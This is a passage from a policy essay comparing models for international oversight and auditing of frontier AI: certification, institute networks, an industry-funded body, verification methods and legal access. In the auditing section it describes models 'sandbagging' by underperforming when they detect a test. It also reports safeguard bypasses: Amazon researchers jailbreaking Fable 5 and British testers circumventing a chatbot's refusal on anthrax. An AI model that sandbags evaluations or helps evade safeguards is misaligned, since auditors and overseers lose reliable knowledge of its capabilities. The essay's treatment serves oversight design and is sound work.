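A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF can put it on its "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines. The country leaves the list after a team visits and confirms that the reforms are real. The "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks to dealings with them.

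Private banks cause most of the harm to a country that FATF blacklists or greylists. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a high-risk client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. Many banks therefore stop doing business in blacklisted countries, which largely cuts those countries off from world finance. Greylisted countries face higher costs and lose investment. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating those standards, argued in Fortune (2026) that they changed behavior without decades of treaty ratification because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion costly. She recommends the same approach for AI.

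FATF has had less success with its most powerful member. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who really owns a company, but FATF never listed the country. Congress passed a disclosure law only in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. Some governments have used the standards as a pretext for pursuing critics at home.

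### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues applied this approach to AI in 2023, proposing an International AI Organization that would judge whether a country's regulation meets minimum standards and certify the country as a whole. National regulators would license and monitor the companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

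The most original part of the plan is its enforcement mechanism. With ordinary sanctions, each state hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. The international organisation could instead require every certified state to write the trade restrictions into its own law, and a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. States would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. The organisation could also monitor companies directly, as a service to countries that cannot afford a regulator.

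Trager's essay of December 2026 proposes the same structure for governments that want to act quickly. Leaders could found the body through a summit declaration, as the G7 did with FATF, and have it running within months. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, make third-party safety evaluations compulsory, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision that can halt the process. Members could refuse to sell to a listed country. The Netherlands would withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory systems.

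According to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the companies that rent out servers and chips would play the part of the banks by analysing activity on their systems and reporting violations. Because every member state would impose the same duty, no provider would need to fear losing customers to a laxer competitor. This is a sensible idea for a developer that rents its computing power, but it works less well for Google, which trains its models on its own machines and would be reporting on itself.

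Trager argues that the body could find out whether the US government requires companies to report incidents by looking up laws and executive orders, without sending inspectors to California. But it would learn very little from them about whether anyone applies the requirement. FATF added grades for practice because countries could score well by passing laws they hardly used. An AI certifier would face the same problem, and would need some way to check a regulator's work against real models.

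In the biological case, the certifier would never see the model. Its staff would ask whether US law requires a test for biological risk and whether a regulator can block a model that fails. No federal regulator currently has a general power to do so. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up only voluntary reviews, and its text rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The body could therefore list the United States before the company had finished training the model. Germany and Kenya would then have to cut themselves off from all American developers, including the careful ones, or ignore the list. I expect most governments in Kenya's position would ignore it.

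The FATF process is also slow. A full review takes more than a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. Listing pressures a government to pass a law, but it is too slow to deal with a dangerous model due out next week.

Countries would give up less sovereignty than they would by admitting international inspectors. The loss would fall mainly on legislatures, which would have to write standards agreed abroad into national law. American officials would still do all the inspecting in America. Trager would also give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, because together they hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Neither would be exempt from the rules, but either could block its own listing unless countries had to stand aside when the group discussed their cases.

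Trager thinks that both would probably join if their trading partners did, and that the body would be worth having even without them, since their companies need customers and materials in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers should pool their markets and admit only models that have passed mandatory testing and independent audits. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), so a founding summit is at least conceivable. The same article mentions Dutch opposition to a new US measure against chip sales to China. If the Dutch resist giving up those sales under American pressure, they may not do so for a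 new standards body either.

### A network of national institutes

Governments already have the beginnings of the third form. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members adopted the new name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members met again in Seoul in 2026. Germany takes part only through the EU, and China is not a member.

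The members' joint exercises show how much work it takes to make test results comparable. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes weekly meetings where experts coordinated the work. Each team recorded its settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers, so that the others could see how these choices affected the scores. The three tests covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, and none measured a dangerous capability.

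A second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and Kenya took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists nine participants in that exercise, not including the United States. Under President Trump, the US institute has moved away from safety toward national security and strategic competitiveness, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*.

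These exercises don't oblige any member to accept another's results, but chemical regulators have had such an obligation since 1981. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and rules of good practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the authorities. AI institutes could adopt the same arrangement once they agree on test methods, so that a developer wouldn't have to give ten governments access to the same model.

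In the biological case, the US or British institute might well find the problem, because both have agreements with leading developers. The institute would report the finding to the company and to its own government. Whether Kenya's institute heard about it would depend on the terms of access, which the developer helps to write. No institute could stop the release unless its national law gave it that power. Members of the network give up almost no sovereignty, and politicians have had little reason to attack it. But members can promise their voters very little, and outsiders depend on whatever the members publish.

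### An industry-funded body under government oversight

Hassabis, a company chief, proposed the fourth form in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and those who deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

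Hassabis, who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants the AI version to get most of its money from industry as well, so that it can afford expert staff and computing power. This would create a conflict of interest, which he would partly address by giving the board a majority of independent members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class". Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could also cover foreign and open models, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories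 if the danger became serious enough.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to make the final decision on releases through a federal agency similar to the one that regulates American aviation. The agency would have the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's June 2026 paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also favors public authority, calling for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The company chiefs agree more closely on international oversight. Axios found that they want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

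The government's role in the plan has since shrunk. In July the Trump administration was considering a self-regulatory body under the SEC, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Choosing a financial regulator made some sense because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. Officials circulated a draft order, but it stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

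By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that nobody has specified its enforcement powers. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, each promising to bring in an independent external auditor. The accord names no auditors, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI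 Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

In the biological case, Hassabis's body would probably catch the problem during the 30-day review, since it would have money, computing power and help from national laboratories with expertise in pathogens. The company and US agencies would see the results. The company could still release the model during the voluntary phase, but once the rule became mandatory it could not release it in the United States. The rule would not by itself prevent a release in Germany or Kenya. Amodei's agency would have the legal power to block the model in the United States from the start, though its power abroad would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

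The United States gives up no sovereignty under this form, but other countries are at a disadvantage, because Germany and Kenya, for example, would be relying on tests that Americans designed, carried out and paid for. German politicians could reasonably ask why they should trust the results. When AI companies offered the G7 a shared framework for standards in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it only if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Those conditions would help Germany more than Kenya, which is not in the G7.

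| Form | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | Non-members | Where the sovereignty cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | International staff at the developer's site | Company and home state in full; other members get the finding | National authorities | Outside its reach unless chip exporters cut them off | Mostly the US and China |
| Certification of countries | National regulators or outside evaluators | National regulator; the certifier sees how well the regulator works | National authorities | Lose trade in AI products and chips | Legislatures in every member state |
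| Network of institutes | National institutes, sometimes jointly | The testing institute and the company; others by agreement | National authorities, where the law allows | Rely on what members publish | Almost nowhere |
| Industry-funded US body | The body's staff with US agencies | Company and US agencies | At first the company; later the body, for the US market | Must pass to enter the US market | Countries that rely on American tests |

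### Open-weight models and military systems

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run privately. The institutes in the network could test such a model without waiting for permission, as they did with Llama, but stopping people from using it would be very hard. If the model in the biological case were Chinese and open, a Kenyan hospital might already be running it on its own server by the time the results came in, and so might someone who intended harm.

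An American standards body could work through the companies that distribute models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests that the United States require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only after they pass a safety certification. This would keep uncertified models away from most businesses, but a determined user could still get the files elsewhere. It would also shut out cheap competitors to the American companies that fund the tests, and foreign governments would certainly notice that. Inspectors could help only if China let them in before a model is published. Certification would press the Chinese government to require testing first, though China has other partners to turn to. In 2026 it announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, which focuses on spreading AI to developing countries,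 according to Perfil.

None of the four forms covers military systems. Trager and colleagues leave out AI built under the direct authority of the state for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to move much more slowly. A government could therefore take over a company's training run and move it outside the rules. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, since a state may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine, although it must first make arrangements with the IAEA. An AI agreement could at least copy that condition and require a state to notify the others when it reclassifies a civilian project. Trager concedes that certification would not catch secret state programs without chip tracking and on-site inspections. The American system already involves some secrecy, since under the June order the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark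 to decide which models are powerful enough to count.

### Combining the forms

Governments could combine certification with the network. National institutes would test the models by agreed methods and accept one another's results. The international body would certify the governments, and its staff would have the right to repeat a sample of the national tests, much as ICAO's auditors visit an airline to judge its regulator. The body could also run tests at the request of countries like Kenya that cannot test everything they use.

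This arrangement would be easier to defend in Congress than an inspectorate, because an American agency would apply American law in American laboratories. Opponents could still attack a listing as a foreign judgment on that law. Even a voluntary federal scheme has met resistance. Lennett reports that in May the White House called off the signing of an almost identical version of the June order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it.

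The agreement would also need an emergency rule that doesn't depend on listing. In the biological case, the American institute would have to tell every member within a few days that the model had crossed the threshold, without sharing the dangerous details. The European Commission could then restrict the model in Germany, and Kenya could tell its hospitals to keep using the old version while the US government decided what to do.

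## Getting lawful access to models in another country

An international body that repeats some national tests needs lawful access to models and records in another country. How much access it needs depends on which claims the developer, or the government supervising the developer, wants others to believe.

### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a developer states that its model cannot guide anyone through making a dangerous virus. An auditor cannot reliably check this by questioning the public version, because a model that refuses to answer may still be capable of answering. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), testers at Britain's AI Security Institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon and turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. Such methods take time and don't always work. The auditor learns more from a version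 without safeguards, and more still by training that version further on biology, which shows what a capable criminal could do with a stolen copy.

If the developer also states that the model performed as well as it could in those tests, the auditor can't confirm this from the answers alone. A model may "sandbag", which means performing below its ability when it detects a test. To look for this, the auditor needs access to the model's internals, such as the network's activity while it processes a question. Copies saved during training also help, since they might show an ability that later seems to vanish.

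To check promises about a company's conduct, an auditor needs more than access to its models. If a developer says it has trained nothing above an agreed size, the auditor needs training logs and records of how the company used its chips, because the auditor can't tell from a finished model what else the company trained. To check that the company followed its own release rules, the auditor needs decision records, incident reports and interviews with staff, who may describe a different process from the one on paper.

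*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. Its example is a developer that protects its public service well but stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, insecurely. An auditor who tested only the public service would give a good report, even though a thief could steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards.

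The same proposal sorts audits into four levels, according to how confident the auditor can be in the result. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level of assurance | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of questions to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
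| 2, moderate | Months of work; a partial view of internals; samples of training logs; computing records; staff interviews | Careless practice; flattering results picked from many; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of access to weights, training data, records and staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
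| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; short-notice visits; tamper-evident logs and hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could do only the first level of audit straight away. They expected the second to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. The sums involved are small compared with the billions that AI companies spend on computing, so access and technique are the harder problems.

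At the first level, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so a foreign government would mostly be getting the company's own claims with an international body's endorsement. The fourth level is for parties that deeply distrust each other. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the US and China might need it, with government involvement and auditors who hold security clearances. A health ministry in Kenya that has to decide whether hospitals should use a new model could make good use of the second level. That level would also be easier to defend in the home state, because the auditor sees only samples of the company's records.

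Any audit goes out of date once the developer changes the model or its safeguards, which can happen within days. Auditors therefore benefit more from a right to return than from one very thorough visit.

### Site visits, re-runs and sealed computing

Some methods let an auditor check a developer's records while seeing fewer of its secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed these methods, assuming that a well-resourced state would try to cheat.

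The simplest method is a site visit. Inspectors count the AI chips in a data centre and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. They need no new technology and see no code. But counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. It also misses any chips that a state has smuggled elsewhere, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory as well.

Inspectors can learn more by re-running part of a training run. The data centre's operator keeps a detailed record of each run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors pick some segments, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and check the results against the record. In principle they learn only whether the results match, but somebody has to bring the code and the weights to that data centre. Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard this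 information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

Inspectors can catch a good deal of cheating by re-running a small sample. Suppose an operator has falsified 5 per cent of its segments, and re-running a false segment always exposes it. If inspectors re-run 50 segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so they have a 92 per cent chance of catching the operator. If only 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance of catching the operator drops to about 40 per cent.

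Re-running covers only the work the operator declared. Inspectors can check for undeclared work by adding up chip time, a method known as compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 40 million of those hours, 3.2 million remain unexplained, so a forbidden training run that needs 5 million could not have taken place there. But two such sites would leave 6.4 million hours unexplained, enough for the forbidden run, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. An operator could also hide illicit work within a declared job, because chips repeat some calculations to save memory and so perform more operations than the job strictly needs.

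Another method, which doesn't involve the code, is for inspectors to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers to users but not the traffic of a large training run. Operators could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, though the limit might also block legitimate work with images and video.

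Confidential computing is the most promising method for testing a finished model. The developer loads the model into a sealed area of the chip and the auditor loads the tests. Only code that both have approved can run there, and neither sees the other's material. This protects the auditor as well, since a developer that could see the tests might train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use. The auditor must also confirm that the model in the sealed area is the one that customers use, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

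In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of these methods needed years of development, and that existing chips might not withstand a determined state. They also pointed out that access can often replace technology, since an inspector who is allowed to read the code needs no special hardware. A legislature that won't let foreigners read its companies' code could pay for sealed hardware instead, but would have to wait for it to be developed.

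### How Washington closed and reopened access in 2026

None of these methods works unless the home state gives the auditor access. Early experience with foreign access was encouraging. CyberScoop reported that British and American government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the voluntary reviews in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 give the US government access to models before any other trusted partner. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it.

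On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

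The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws in the company's own tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was at first restored only for a set of American organisations.

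The British government spent the first weekend of the shutdown asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain had no claim to keep using the two models, even though its AI Security Institute had tested them before their release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with this early access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

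Over the summer, the US government tightened its control by asking OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that companies' lists of trusted partners would also need government approval from then on, although a White House official still called participation voluntary.

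Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without including the British institute in pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out of testing one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

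Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the British tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless American agencies had tested those models first. It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause, but Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute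 no explanation.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped secure it. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

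The September request seems to have had no legal force, so the companies could probably have refused it. But a developer that needs Washington's goodwill for its next release has little reason to refuse. The reversal allows developers to share models with Britain but doesn't require them to. Britain won the reversal through ministerial lobbying and a royal summit, and Kenya doesn't have the same connections or claim on Washington's attention.

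The June directive would be a bigger problem for an international auditor because it applied to people as well as places. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that letting foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model can count as a "deemed export", even though nothing leaves the country. Most of an international body's staff would be foreign nationals in the United States, so a similar directive would stop them working at the developer's office in California, however secure the building was.

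In Britain the shutdown strengthened the case for homegrown AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that the country could not rely on access to the most advanced models, and Trager called AI a "core national capability". A government that takes this advice may spend its money on domestic models and have less left for shared testing.

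### Searches and delegated decisions under American law

Even a US president who supported international inspections could not open an AI laboratory to them by treaty alone, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. But the Court made such warrants easy to get. A judge can grant one without any suspicion of wrongdoing if the agency chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. Closely regulated industries get less protection, but in 2015 the Court counted only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. AI developers would have a good argument that they don't belong on that list.

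Congress has already applied these rules to international inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows routine inspections of declared chemical plants and "challenge" inspections of any site where another member suspects a violation. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, it attached 28 conditions. If a company refuses entry for a routine inspection, the US government must get an administrative warrant of the kind the Court described in 1978. For a challenge inspection, it must show a judge probable cause, as in a criminal case. Inspectors may not send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. In 1998 Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Congress also let companies seek compensation from the US government if they lost trade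 secrets because of inspectors' conduct.

These conditions helped win over a sceptical Senate, and inspectors have visited American chemical plants regularly ever since. The warrant rule barely hinders inspectors, and a senator can tell voters that an American judge stands between the company and the foreign official. The presidential veto is a much greater obstacle, because it applies to exactly the sites that other countries would worry about most. Nobody tested the veto in the treaty's first 25 years, because no member requested a challenge inspection anywhere.

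An AI agreement with the same terms would let the auditor run tests on machines in the United States but bar it from taking weights or logs out of the country. That restriction is sensible security, but it would require other governments to trust American machines. This is one reason to invest in sealed computing that both sides can check.

American law also limits what an outside body can decide. In the 2006 ozone ruling, *NRDC v. EPA*, the court treated limits on the pesticide methyl bromide that the treaty's members had later agreed on as a political commitment that judges could not enforce. In 2004, the same court held in *US Telecom Association v. FCC* that a federal agency may ask outsiders for facts and advice but may not let them make its decisions unless Congress clearly allows it.

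An American agency could therefore act on an international auditor's report, but if the auditor later lowered a threshold, the agency would have to adopt the new one through its own procedures. Those procedures would at least give companies a hearing in their own country.

### European and Chinese limits

The European Union has a similar rule. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authority in charge of coal and steel could give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise, but not wide discretion over policy. The Court has since relaxed this rule slightly. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban certain trades in an emergency, because legislation limited when and how the regulator could act.

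An auditor would probably fit within these limits if it measured models against fixed criteria, but probably not if it could choose what level of danger Europeans should tolerate. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. The Commission could appoint an international body's staff as its experts and keep the final decision for itself.

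In China the main obstacle is getting government permission. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An international auditor might not count as a law enforcement agency, but few managers in China would want to rely on that. Companies must also pass a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and officials have wide power to treat information as a state secret. The 2021 law does provide for requests under treaties, so the government could agree to give an auditor access. If it later withdrew permission, a Chinese court would be unlikely to overrule it.

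### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit papers

The best evidence that outside pressure can change Chinese practice comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, including those abroad, that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China refused to let the PCAOB inspect properly and treated audit papers as possible state secrets. In 2011 the SEC, the US financial regulator, demanded papers from Deloitte's Shanghai firm in a fraud case. The firm said that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over and that its partners could go to prison for doing so.

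In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted it had invented about $300 million of sales. That year Congress passed a law requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The Senate approved the bill unanimously. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put about 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

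Chinese regulators then made concessions. In April 2022 they proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must take the main role in foreign inspections, and in August they signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete papers and question staff. Inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive items, such as personal data. That autumn, more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board withdrew its declaration, and Congress shortened the deadline for any future refusal to two years.

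The inspectors found serious faults in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In each case the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board noted that first inspections in other countries had often produced similar results. In 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million after finding that staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

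The threat caused losses before anyone carried it out. When the SEC named the first five companies in March 2022, an index of Chinese shares in New York fell by about 10 per cent in a day, and American investors bore part of the loss. Two weeks before the August agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two state airlines followed in early 2023. China therefore opened its audit papers partly by withdrawing some of the most sensitive companies from inspection.

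An AI auditor could learn from how Congress designed the threat. Congress put the deadline in a statute, so neither the SEC nor a president seeking a trade deal could easily bargain it away. The demand was also narrow, and Chinese companies badly wanted American investors' money. But the law was popular in Congress partly because it sent American inspectors abroad, whereas an AI auditor would send foreign inspectors into America. If the European Union similarly threatened to bar American developers from its market, it would have to be prepared for its own hospitals and factories to lose the models they use. A developer might also prefer to leave Europe, as PetroChina left the New York Stock Exchange.

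### Access terms that could outlast a government

Voluntary access ended in 2026 without a vote, a hearing or a published reason. No agreement can stop a determined government from closing access, but good terms can make it act openly and face some consequences.

The home state should write the right of access into its own statute, since a president can reverse a letter or an understanding between ministers within days. The statute could reasonably let American agencies test a new model first, but only for a fixed period, say two weeks. After that the international auditor would get the model automatically, with enough time left to test it before release. The law should also create a standing export licence for auditors who have passed security checks, so that their nationality doesn't shut them out. An inspector might spy for a government, which is a reason for those checks and for keeping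 weights and logs on machines inside the home state.

Congress would probably insist that the president be able to veto international tests of American models, as it did for chemical weapons inspections. The agreement could require the president to issue each veto in writing, notify every member and renew the veto every 30 days. Other members would then at least know that nobody outside the United States had tested the model.

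Developers could also sign multi-year contracts with the auditor. If a government informally asked a developer to withhold a model, the developer could answer that its contract requires it to give access. The government would then have to drop the request or issue a formal order, which the developer could challenge in court. The contract would also set out what happens if the developer itself refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses without good reason, as financial auditors do.

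If the auditor still lacks access after a deadline, it should have to declare publicly that it cannot inspect, as the PCAOB did in 2021. Importing countries could set the consequences in law beforehand. They might first stop government purchases of new models from that developer and restrict private sales only after a year, while letting existing users keep the version the auditor last passed. A hospital would then not suddenly lose its software because of a dispute between governments, and a minister could carry out the threat without having to defend harm to patients.

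The United States and China would each want the other to stay open to inspectors too. A strict reciprocity clause might help win support for the agreement in both countries, but if one laboratory in Beijing closed its doors, inspectors could also lose access to laboratories in California. It would be safer to let a government suspend only the right that the other had denied. If China refused to show training logs, for example, the US could withhold its own logs but would still have to allow tests of its models.

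## Keeping the auditor independent of companies and powerful states

Even an auditor with secure access can be captured, meaning that those it audits, or one powerful state, steer it toward their own interests and against its mandate. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few firms each have a great deal at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against them. Frontier AI fits this account well. A failed test could delay a model that cost a developer billions, so the developer will send engineers and lawyers to dispute the result, and hardly any citizen will follow the argument.

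An auditor can be captured without bribes or bad faith. Testers and developers often studied together, live in the same few cities and share a view of which dangers are serious, so testers may come to accept the company's explanations readily. Such capture is hard to prove, because a lenient finding may be correct. An outsider has to show that the auditor's errors consistently favor the company, as a group of economists did for auditors of factories in western India.

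### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules.

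The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed group, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors had probably never taken the readings they reported. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

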